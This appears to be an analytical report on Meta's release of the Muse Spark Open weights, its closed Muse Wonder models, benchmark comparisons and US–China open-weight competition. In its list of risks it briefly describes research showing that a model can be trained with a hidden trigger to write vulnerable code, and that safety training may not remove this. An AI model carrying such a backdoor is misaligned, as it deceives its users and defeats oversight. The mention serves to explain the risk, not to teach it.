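Meta has kept the base model of Muse Wonder closed as well. Meta says both Wonder models have larger and stronger bases than 1.3, and that it trained them at Prometheus, a data center that uses about a gigawatt of power. Outside developers with enough money could try to bring Muse Spark Open to the level of 1.3 through more post-training, but matching Wonder that way would be much harder.

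Meta's own research supports this. It compared 1.3 with Wonder Full on tasks Meta had targeted in post-training and on unfamiliar ones. For a given score on the targeted tasks, Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones than the trend for 1.3 would predict. Meta attributes the difference to Wonder Full's stronger base model. So a developer who trains Muse Spark Open on coding tasks might match Wonder on similar tasks but fall behind on others.

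### How far behind the open model is

| Model | Released | Days before the open release | Index, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 (parent) | August 5 | 71 | no score given here |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | September 2 | 43 | 37 |
| Muse Wonder (max) | October 12 | 3 | 44 |
| Muse Spark Open | October 15 | 0 | mid-twenties to 37 (estimate) |

The lag is short, at a little over two months, but the gap in capability is harder to measure. If the estimate for Muse Spark Open is right, the model is between 7 and about 20 points behind Wonder, and somewhere between level with 1.3 and more than 10 points behind it. Meta's Terminal-Bench 2.1 results suggest a clear gap between the open model and 1.3. The open model failed 23.6 percent of the time, about twice as often as 1.3 at 11.2 percent, though Meta may have changed its test settings between the two runs.

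Wonder Full is hard to rank against other models because Meta offers it only inside Muse Code. According to Lambert, the two Wonder models trail only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and are similar to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

*Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Wang called 1.3 better than any current Chinese model when Meta launched it. If he was right, opening 1.3 instead of 1.2 would have made it the strongest open-weight model in the world. The main argument that Muse Spark Open added little danger was that stronger Chinese weights were already public, and that argument wouldn't have applied to 1.3.

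### The reasons Meta gives

Meta says it released the model because "we want everyone to have access to the best models". This is an odd reason to release a model that is not among its best, unless "access" includes paid access to the closed ones. Meta also says open weights help safety research advance across the field, a purpose an older model can serve well. Wang has said he expects companies to try the model at small scale and then "ramp up".

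On release day, Wang gave the clearest explanation of why Meta keeps its best models closed. He cited "both safety and capabilities" and said that Meta would "generally not open-source our most powerful models" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*).

It is unclear what Wang means by "capabilities". He could mean that stronger models can do more harm, which would repeat the safety reason, or that Meta wants to keep an advantage over competitors, which would be a commercial reason. 财经网's *Meta发布开源AI模型，核心尖端技术仍保持闭源* (2026) describes the release as one of Meta's steps toward turning its AI investment into revenue.

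Zuckerberg doesn't seem to have given a separate reason for keeping Wonder's weights closed. Constantin contrasts Wang's policy with Zuckerberg's remark on the Sources podcast about five weeks earlier that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and then not release them. The two positions are less contradictory than they look, because Zuckerberg was talking about models that the public can't use at all, and anyone can pay to use Wonder.

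Zuckerberg's August essay, which warns about concentrated control of superintelligence, is harder to reconcile with keeping Meta's best models closed. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that he wanted advanced AI to be "broadly distributed". A paid API lets many people use a model but leaves Meta in control of it.

Constantin suggests that the AI Act's exemption for open models was another motive. That is a weak explanation for this release, because the Muse Model License probably disqualifies the model from it. If the exemption had been a priority, Meta could have used Apache 2.0, as it did for Glimmer.

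The case for the whole strategy goes roughly like this:

1. The best model brings in the most revenue, and publishing its weights would destroy much of that revenue.
2. An older model attracts developers at little cost, and some of them later pay Meta.
3. Waiting before publishing weights makes the release safer.
4. Meta should therefore sell its best model and open an older one.

### What Meta earns from a closed model

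钛媒体's *Meta推出新模型Muse Wonder，扎克伯格称跻身AI前沿* reports that Meta charges from 20 cents per million tokens for API access to Wonder, and up to $200 a month for a Wonder Full subscription. If the weights were public, competition among hosts would push the price down toward the cost of running the model.

So far, advertising pays for Meta's AI. PPC Land puts Meta's advertising revenue at $59.36 billion in one quarter. Meta would need almost a million people paying $200 a month to bring in 1 percent of that.

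Selling access to Wonder is unlikely to pay for Meta's investment soon. Meta's chief executive recalled on the podcast Cheeky Pint that, before seeing the models, the company had decided to spend something like "$100 billion, $200 billion". Recovering $100 billion in one year from $200-a-month subscriptions would take about 42 million subscribers, even if serving them cost nothing. Business customers could provide part of that revenue.

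Zuckerberg expects much of the return to come from Meta's own products and from running the company better. Wonder will reach paying users of the Muse agent first, and Meta plans to use it to develop specialized models for everyone else. Meta could do all of this if Wonder's weights were public, but competitors could then build their own personal agents on a model that Meta had paid to train.

Meta should earn more from Wonder by keeping it closed, although direct sales are probably small compared with the company's spending. The larger benefit may be keeping the model away from competitors. Investors seem to have liked the launch, as Meta's shares rose about 4 percent that day, according to AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

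### Whether free users become customers

Wang's "ramp up" could mean that a company uses Muse Spark Open more widely or that it moves to one of Meta's closed models. Meta gains a customer only in the second case. If a company tests Muse Spark Open on one project and then rents it from Together AI for the whole business, Together AI gets the money, and Meta gets at most whatever share it has negotiated under its license. If the company runs the model on its own servers, Meta gets nothing.

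Some users are very unlikely to move to Meta's closed models. A hospital that chose open weights to keep patient records on site won't want to send them to Meta's API. Others need open weights because closed models refuse their work. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against an attack because closed models restrict cybersecurity tasks. A stronger closed model with the same restrictions wouldn't have helped.

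The companies most likely to switch to Meta's closed models are those that rent Muse Spark Open because it is cheap. They already send their data to an outside host, and changing providers usually takes little work. They would also find the closed models fairly familiar, since they come from the same family. But these companies could just as easily switch back or move to another developer. In November Meta gave them a cheaper closed option, Muse Ember, which scores 36 on version 5 of the index and may well be as good as the open model. That makes it more plausible that some will switch, but it also lets Meta compete for price-conscious customers without giving a model away.

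Llama doesn't settle whether developers who use an open model will go on to pay for a better closed one. It attracted many developers, but for most of its history Meta had no better paid model to sell them.

The release could still pay off with a low conversion rate. Suppose $N$ companies try the open model and a fraction $c$ of them become customers, while a fraction $d$ of Meta's $M$ existing customers switch to the free model. If all of them spend about the same, Meta comes out ahead when

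$$cN > dM$$

If a developer has 1,000 customers and attracts 10,000 newcomers, converting 1 percent of the newcomers would make up for losing 10 percent of its customers. For a developer with 100,000 customers, the same gain would make up for losing only 0.1 percent. Meta opened its API to all developers only in July 2026, so it probably had far fewer customers to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic. This may explain why opening an older model suits Meta better than it would suit either of those companies.

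Meta can also benefit from people who never pay. Outside engineers who make Muse Spark Open faster may find methods that work for 1.3, because the two share a base. Researchers may discover weaknesses that Meta can fix in its products. These benefits are plausible, but Meta hasn't published figures for them or for conversions to paid use.

### What a delay achieves when models improve quickly

Delaying an open release can reduce risk by giving people time to prepare. While Muse Spark 1.2 was available only through Meta, the company could see how people misused it and train the open version accordingly. Software developers can use the time to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers get the weights. Zuckerberg has proposed giving the US government early access to the most powerful models, along with engineers to patch security problems, as PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the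 Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* reports.

Ten weeks is enough to patch some programs, but many organizations take longer to install updates. It is far too short for most defenses against biological weapons. The delay also applied only to the weights, since customers could use 1.2 through Meta's services from the first day.

Faster progress makes the problem worse. If Meta always waited ten weeks, defenders would have the same amount of time for each release but more new abilities to prepare for. If it instead opened each model once its best one was a certain distance ahead, the delay itself would shrink. With a required gap of $g$ index points and progress of $r$ points a month, the delay in months is

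$$L = \frac{g}{r}$$

A 10-point gap equals five months of progress at 2 points a month, or two months at 5 points a month. At Wonder's launch, Zuckerberg said that Meta was already working on something more advanced and that its model development might speed up noticeably, 钛媒体 reports.

Other developers can also shorten the delay by distillation, which means training a model on Wonder's answers. They can do this without its weights if they collect enough answers. Zuckerberg defended the practice in his essay, writing that "you can learn from anything you can observe." But Lambert reports that the conditions of Meta's license extend to the outputs of Muse Spark Open, which would make the license more restrictive than Zuckerberg's position.

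A more basic problem with Wang's rule is that "our most powerful models" is a relative description. Wonder will stop fitting it when Meta releases something better, even though Wonder's ability to cause harm won't have changed. A trailing policy can therefore make releases safer only if Meta also sets a fixed limit on what it will publish. Meta's safety framework is supposed to provide that limit. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports a promise that Meta's board will approve the safety criteria and review whether releases meet them.

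### What other developers open and withhold

| Developer | Open weights | Kept closed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, with Llama | Its best released models | Little of what it released |
| Meta, with Muse | An older large model and a small one | Its best models, and the cheap Muse Ember |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, made to be open | Its main GPT models |
| Google | Gemma, a line of smaller models | Gemini |
| Anthropic | None of its Claude models | Claude |
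| Moonshot AI and Z.ai | Leading models such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 | Much less than the US companies |

OpenAI and Google mostly open models made for release, which is closer to Meta's approach with Glimmer. They can choose the size and abilities of an open model in advance, and they don't reveal the base of a product they still sell. But neither company gives outsiders a former flagship to study. xAI set a closer precedent for Muse Spark Open when it published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, while it was already selling Grok 4.

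Moonshot and Z.ai are the main evidence that a developer can earn money from its best model without closing it. They sell access themselves and can use license thresholds to get a share of what other hosts earn. But their example doesn't show that this business could support spending on Meta's scale. They may also have more to gain from openness than Meta, since some foreign companies that won't send data to a Chinese API will run Chinese weights on their own servers.

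Meta could copy their approach by opening Wonder under a license that charges large hosts. It would probably earn less per customer but reach more customers. Wang's statement suggests Meta has decided against this for now. The safety argument for waiting is also stronger for Wonder than it was for 1.2.

### Plans for later models

On release day, Wang also said it was important to keep opening good models over time and that Meta intended to do so, according to 第一财经's *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源* (2026). He didn't name a model or a date.

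In September, Meta said it hadn't decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, the next candidate. Constantin later wrote that Meta had "answered with a different model instead", but Meta had promised to open 1.2 before 1.3 came out, so the October release doesn't reveal much about its plans for 1.3. If Meta had waited the same 71 days as it did with 1.2, it would have opened 1.3 on November 12. As of early December, it hadn't opened 1.3 and apparently hadn't announced a decision.

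Opening 1.3 would be a fairly small technical step because a modified version of its base model is already public. Opening Wonder would be a much larger step. Wang's word "generally" allows for an exception, but Meta doesn't appear to have said whether or when it will open Wonder.

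## What the release changed between US and Chinese open-weight developers

Lambert estimates that Muse Spark Open roughly halved the gap between the best American and the best Chinese open-weight models. The effect didn't last long. Moonshot published a stronger Chinese model within three weeks, and Amazon published a stronger American one on December 1.

Press coverage treated the release as a move in a race with China. Mousicos (2026), in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, and Challenges China*, writes that the release could give the West "a significant leg-up". A race in open weights could be about capability (who publishes the best models), adoption (whose models people use) or influence over the tools that everyone builds with. One country can lead in capability while another leads in tools. For example, an Ohio company that runs GLM 5.3 on NVIDIA chips, with an inference engine written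 in California, is using a Chinese model with American hardware and software.

### How Chinese models took the lead

In 2024 Meta had the leading open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. It defines an open model's lag as the time from the first day a public closed model had scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public.

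| Open-weight model | Country | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | US | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | China | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | China | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | China | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | US | 175 days |

The best Chinese open-weight model is now about as close to the best closed models as Llama 3.1 was two years ago. So China's lead in open weights owes a lot to American developers falling behind, as Meta did with Llama 4 and then by keeping its Muse models closed.

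DeepSeek-R1 got far more attention than its 130-day lag would suggest, but it did little to change how people worked. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but considers GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the US to weeks (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*), but a Mozilla report put the gap at four months (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

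The most recent comparisons with closed models look worse for China. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, notes that no Chinese model is in the top ten of the latest Intelligence Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro is twelfth with 47 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65. By Raschka's measure, the same model was only 93 days behind on December 3. The 18-point gap and the 93-day lag can both be true because closed models have improved a lot in a short time.

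### How much the October gap shrank

Lambert estimates that without Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. That count depends heavily on a weak Western baseline. The best American score before that week was Inkling's 26, so any Chinese model scoring 27 or higher would count. Versions from the same developer would also count separately, including GLM 5.2 and 5.3, which share a base model.

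Mistral, a French company, had already announced a model that scored 38 on the same index when Meta released Muse Spark Open, and it published the weights two weeks later. Without Meta's release, the best Western open model at the end of October would have scored only about one point lower, so the release made more difference to the standing of the US than to that of the West.

Lambert's other estimate is that the gap between the best American and Chinese models halved. On the October index it shrank from 19 points to 6, which is more than half. Other tests give very different answers. Amazon (2026) published results for many open models when it released Ergo, and they allow a rough check. GLM 5.3 can stand for the Chinese leaders in October, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra for the American models before Muse Spark Open. (Inkling was slightly better than Nemotron, but Amazon didn't include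 it.) The share of the gap that Meta closed is then

$$\frac{\text{Muse Spark Open} - \text{Nemotron}}{\text{GLM 5.3} - \text{Nemotron}}$$

| Test | GLM 5.3 | Muse Spark Open | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 69.5 | 56.6 | 3.7 | 80% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 62.2 | 49.7 | 3.0 | 79% |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private coding test) | 44.3 | 28.1 | 4.1 | 60% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 30.2 | 11.1 | 3.6 | 28% |
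| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 36.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 14% |

Muse Spark Open came close to GLM 5.3 on the tests where GLM 5.3 does well. On the hardest tests, it trailed by nearly as much as the older American models did. Amazon ran most of these tests and was promoting a competitor, but Terminal-Bench 4.0 results that Mistral took from Artificial Analysis are similar. Muse Spark Open scored 6 percent and GLM 5.3 scored 40 percent.

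Version 5 of the Intelligence Index relies on harder tests. Amazon and Mistral give results for four of them, which carry 45 percent of the total weight. Muse Spark Open would earn about 9 points from those four, and Mistral Large 4 about 14. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists the Mistral model at 26 on version 5 and GLM 5.3 at 32. If Muse Spark Open matched Mistral Large 4 on everything else, it would score about 21, putting the gap to GLM 5.3 at 11 points instead of 6. That is a better-founded guess than the range of mid-twenties to 37 suggested by the October scores.

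祁, who writes from a Chinese perspective and whose country's models also lost ground, defends the new version's change in criteria. He argues that a model's ability to finish complex coding work and operate for a long time as an agent now matters more than its ability to answer factual questions. Cloutier and colleagues make a related point, that "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". A critic could object that the criteria changed just as American open models were catching up.

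### Beam, Mistral Large 4 and what followed

Reflection released the weights of Beam one day after Meta released Muse Spark Open. Beam has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and an Apache 2.0 license. *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) describes Beam as intended to rival GLM-5.2, though Z.ai had replaced that model with GLM-5.3 by then.

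Reflection wanted Beam to finish tasks in fewer tokens, so it penalized the model in training for using unnecessary ones. Its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, that a naive penalty teaches a model not to solve the task at all. Suppose a solved task earns 1 point and every thousand tokens cost 0.01. An attempt that takes $T$ thousand tokens and succeeds with probability $p$ is worth, on average,

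$$p - 0.01\,T$$

Giving up immediately scores about zero. On a task that takes 30,000 tokens, giving up therefore scores better on average than trying whenever the chance of success is below 30 percent, which might be most of the time early in training. Reflection addressed this by running more than 100 million attempts in four weeks on 10,500 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs, so that the model became good enough for trying to score better than giving up.

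Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on October 29. The model has about a trillion parameters, with 52 billion active, counting the layers that convert tokens to and from vectors. Mistral calls it the best open-weight model for coding. On FrontierCode 2.0 it scored 19.7 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 19.3, a difference of about half a task if each model tried all 132 tasks once. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 41 percent and GLM 5.3 scored 40.

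That narrow lead on Terminal-Bench lasted only six days, until Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face on November 4 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Moonshot describes the model on its Kimi blog as being in the three-trillion-parameter class, and KIberblick reports a Terminal-Bench 4.0 score of 67 percent. Z.ai followed with GLM-5.4 later in November.

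Amazon's Ergo then overtook Muse Spark Open among American models. Raschka's gallery labels it as having 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. These are Amazon's figures for the models with the most relevant dates:

| Model | Country | Weights public | DeepSWE | AutomationBench-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | China | August | 69.5 | 62.2 |
| Muse Spark Open | US | October 15 | 56.6 | 49.7 |
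| Beam | US | October 16 | 42.0 | 48.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | October 29 | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 4 | 77.9 | 73.3 |
| Ergo | US | December 1 | 74.2 | 70.0 |

The DeepSWE scores are from Amazon's own runs, and the AutomationBench-AA scores are from the public leaderboard. The top models rank in the same order on both. Amazon also lists Inkling 2 Small, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines that beats Muse Spark Open on DeepSWE by more than ten points. So Wang's claim to have the most capable US open-weight model was out of date less than seven weeks after he made it.

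The gap between the two countries depends a lot on when it is measured. On DeepSWE, Muse Spark Open was 13 points behind the best Chinese model in this table when it came out and 21 points behind after Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo is 4 points behind. Raschka's measure puts the two countries' leaders about three months apart in December, but this figure is less precise than it looks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on his scale and Ergo scores 323. The three months are the time between two releases of Anthropic's Claude Fable, so a model can gain several points without shortening its lag, then gain one more and shorten it by months.

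Reflection, Mistral and Amazon were already building their models before Meta's release, though Meta might have affected when they released them. Reflection previewed Beam on October 5 and Mistral previewed its model on October 6, both before Meta published anything. Amazon says it designed Ergo together with an inference system built on its own chips, which must have taken much longer than seven weeks.

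### Downloads and use

Adoption is harder to measure than capability. A student who never opens the files and a host that serves a million people from one copy each count as one download. Token counts are better for hosted use, but they exclude everyone who runs a model privately.

The counts available for 2025 suggest that Chinese models had caught up with American ones or passed them. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers had about 17 percent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, compared with just under 16 percent for American developers. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13 percent of all tokens over roughly the same period and reached nearly 30 percent in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models, so the Chinese share is probably higher there than in business at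 large. Both sets of figures are over a year old and predate every model in the table above.

Demand for open models has grown a lot since then. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a host that now offers Muse Spark Open, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Fireworks hosts models from both countries, so its total doesn't show which country gained. Marshall writes that many US companies have adopted Chinese open models because they cost less.

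Lambert says Western open-weight models get "astonishingly more adoption" than Chinese ones with the same performance for their size, even though the Chinese models usually come out first. He gives no figures in that article, but his claim can still be consistent with a Chinese lead in total downloads. For example, if 20 Chinese models had 10,000 users each and 3 Western models had 40,000 each, each Western model would have four times as many users as each Chinese one, but the Chinese models would have 200,000 users in total and the Western ones 120,000.

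The reason developers would prefer Western models is unclear. Some may distrust Chinese models, and some may work for companies that don't allow them. Western model makers may also have better relations with the cloud companies through which businesses buy software. If trust is the main reason, Muse Spark Open should benefit. If Western models have been popular mostly because they came in convenient sizes, it might not do as well, since it has 816 billion parameters.

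Lambert's comparison also assumes equal performance at equal size, but GLM 5.3 is slightly smaller than Muse Spark Open and scores higher. Among Chinese models, Muse Spark Open's closest matches are GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3, and its performance falls somewhere between theirs. To choose it over GLM 5.3, users would have to prefer Western models enough to accept a slightly larger model with lower scores.

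Four providers on OpenRouter listed Muse Spark Open on the first day, all at the same price, according to Marshall, which makes it easy to try. But Antonoglou told Marshall that the models generating the most tokens on OpenRouter are mid-sized models like Beam, which developers use for everyday work. Muse Spark Open has nearly twice as many active parameters as Beam, so each token takes about 1.8 times as much computation. Antonoglou was promoting a competing model, but his point makes sense for agents, which use enormous numbers of tokens on routine steps.

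### Influence over the tools

A model can spread its developer's software even if few people choose the model for its own sake. Meta released Muse Spark Open with kernels for the inference engine SGLang, support for further training in TorchTitan, and optimizations for four chip makers. Much of this depends on PyTorch, which began at Meta and now belongs to a foundation. Engineers who learn to tune Muse Spark Open with these tools will probably use them for other models too.

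The US already led in the software and chips used to run open-weight models. Chinese developers publish their weights in formats that American inference engines can load, and their users often run the models on NVIDIA chips. Meta's release therefore strengthened an existing lead more than it regained a lost one.

This influence also gives Meta little advantage over Chinese developers, because the tools are open. SGLang runs Chinese models, and if Meta's kernels speed up a common operation, Z.ai's customers may be able to use them too.

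Amazon built Ergo with its Trainium chips in mind, and if Ergo becomes popular, more developers will have a reason to rent those chips. Meta doesn't sell chips or general cloud services, so it has less to gain from steering users toward particular hardware.

Companies also train their own products from base models, and the Chinese lead in capability has already influenced this work in the US. Harvey, for instance, built its legal model on Kimi K3. A company that has spent months tuning one base model can't switch to another just by changing a line of code, so the best base model in a given month may keep some of its users for years.

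### What the two governments have done

Both governments favor open weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that the US needed leading open models, partly because businesses and researchers around the world could adopt them as standards. A month later, China's State Council called for support for open-source AI communities in its "AI Plus" plan. According to a headline linked by The Straits Times, Xi Jinping has said that one country should not dominate AI, a message that suits a country whose developers release their models for free.

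US policy in 2026 has combined help for American open models with pressure on Chinese ones. In June, President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. On August 4, the White House showed AI companies a testing framework that excludes American open-weight models, according to 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report that relays American media. The framework is voluntary and covers closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. People familiar with it said open-weight models might also be reviewed later if their abilities improved sharply.

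The exemption presumably covered Muse Spark Open. It spares American developers a delay, but it applies the lighter rule to models that nobody can withdraw after a mistake.

The administration has considered several ways to restrict Chinese models but has banned little. After Kimi K3 came out, officials weighed procurement restrictions, cybersecurity warnings and regulatory pressure to discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright, according to Axios reporting cited in ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). In 2025, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a license. It had not done so as of October 15, the day of Meta's release, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

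Zhou sees the American response as a mixture of procurement bans, support for domestic open models and technical defenses against distillation. Companies supply the technical defenses. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing the conversation history in ways that could expose a model's reasoning.

Neither government appears to have commented officially on Muse Spark Open. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Reflection has closer ties to Washington, including deals with several US agencies.

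### The case that the US needs strong open models

The national-interest argument for releases like Meta's is that developers build on the best free weights they can get. If those are Chinese, American companies come to depend on Chinese technology, which carries risks. By this argument, releasing Muse Spark Open made the US safer because the model is good enough for many of those companies to switch to.

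The claim about developers is only partly true. Lambert's finding suggests that developers often prefer a Western model to a Chinese one that performs equally well for its size, though price and license also affect the choice. His comparison doesn't cover whether developers would accept a slightly weaker model to get a Western one. If some would, a Chinese lead in capability is less of a threat than it seems, and the US needs models that are close to the best, not necessarily the best. Still, Harvey's choice of Kimi K3 shows that a large enough lead can outweigh any such preference.

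The risks of depending on Chinese weights vary a lot in how serious they are:

- **Data leaving the country.** This is a risk when a company uses a Chinese API. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them in Ohio sends nothing to Beijing.
- **Hidden behavior.** Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a developer can train a model to write safe code when the prompt gives one year and vulnerable code when it gives another, and that standard safety training may not remove the habit. Nobody can rule this out by reading the weights. That applies to American models too, but a US customer can sue Meta and would struggle to sue Moonshot.
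- **Weak refusals.** Older DeepSeek models were easy to misuse. The record of newer Chinese models is mixed. In Mistral's tests of harmful cyber requests, Kimi K3 refused 94 percent and GLM 5.3 refused 87, while Google's American open model, Gemma 4, refused 84. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused only 51.
- **Losing future versions.** A Chinese developer could close its next model, or its government could order it to. Downloaded copies would keep working but would slowly go out of date. Meta's users face the same risk, since Meta closed its best models in April.
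- **Action by Washington.** A company that builds on Kimi might have to rebuild its product if the US restricts Moonshot. For many American businesses this may be the most practical concern, and it comes from their own government.

The risk of hidden behavior seems the strongest reason for a bank or a defense supplier to want an American model. Demand for one is evident, since Amazon says customers had asked it for an open-weight model from a US provider (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). Reflection's chief executive says that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open", but that is an argument for open weights in general, and Kimi K3 satisfies it just as well as Beam does.

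Whether Muse Spark Open was good enough to switch to depends on the work. Lambert thinks it was, because it is better than GLM 5.2, which he thinks made open agents practical. On office automation and ordinary software tasks, it is within about 13 points of GLM 5.3. It isn't good enough for long, difficult terminal jobs, where it succeeds about one time in 20. Its license is also an obstacle for some companies. By December, customers who wanted American weights could get much better results from Ergo, so the argument for a strong American model now depends less on Meta. Having several suppliers is still useful, because any one of them might stop publishing.

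### Whether Chinese developers gain from Meta's weights

Publishing weights also makes them available to competitors. A Chinese company can study Muse Spark Open, train it further or use its answers to train another model. Meta's license places conditions on these uses, but Meta would find them hard to enforce in China. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control when they publish, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. After October 15, the model's files were no longer a point where such controls could work.

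Open weights are in some ways a better source for distillation than an API. A person with a local copy can ask unlimited questions without anyone noticing and read all the reasoning the model writes. They can also see the exact probability of every possible next token, which carries more information than the chosen token. A downloaded model has no equivalent of Anthropic's defenses against distillation.

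Muse Spark Open was weaker than the best Chinese models, which limits the harm to American interests. Z.ai would learn little about coding from a model that codes worse than its own. It might learn something from Meta's handling of audio, or from comparing the open model with answers from the closed Muse Spark 1.3, which shares its base. The objection that publishing weights harms American interests would be much stronger for Muse Wonder. 祁 thinks American companies' efforts to stop their abilities from spreading will force Chinese developers to rely more on their own chips, data and methods. Opening a leading American model would remove much of that pressure.

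American developers can study Kimi K3 as freely as Chinese developers can study Muse Spark Open. Chinese open models have been stronger, so American developers have probably had more to learn than Chinese developers.

### Whether racing adds risk

Suppose two developers can each spend two weeks on quick safety tests or six weeks on thorough ones before releasing a model, and whoever releases first gets most of the users. If both take six weeks, each has the same chance of releasing first as if both take two. But if only one takes six weeks, it loses most of the users to the other, so both have a reason to hurry. Hurrying is riskier with open weights because neither developer can withdraw a bad release.

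Mistral's release looks a little like this. KIberblick reports that Mistral noticed during the preview that Large 4 might make it easier to attack other people's systems, and that it plans to tighten its safeguards over the coming months. Mistral still published the weights on schedule. Anyone running the October version will have to install a new one to get the improvements. However, Mistral measured a 97 percent refusal rate for Large 4 on harmful cyber requests, the highest among the open models it compared.

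Moonshot's behavior is evidence against the simple version of the argument. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data from the model before publishing the weights, even though cyber ability might have won it customers. Only Moonshot can say how much it removed. Meta's record is mixed. It took more than nine weeks to release the model after promising to open Muse Spark 1.2, which doesn't look like panic, but it did so before finishing the full evaluation report.

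Racing is most dangerous when a release raises the level of ability that anyone can download. Kimi K3.1 Pro apparently did this, but Muse Spark Open didn't, because better Chinese weights were already public. If American policy aims to give companies an alternative to Chinese models, models slightly behind the Chinese leaders can do that at little extra risk. Aiming for the strongest open weights in the world is riskier, because each success will release abilities that nobody could download before and give Chinese developers a new score to beat.
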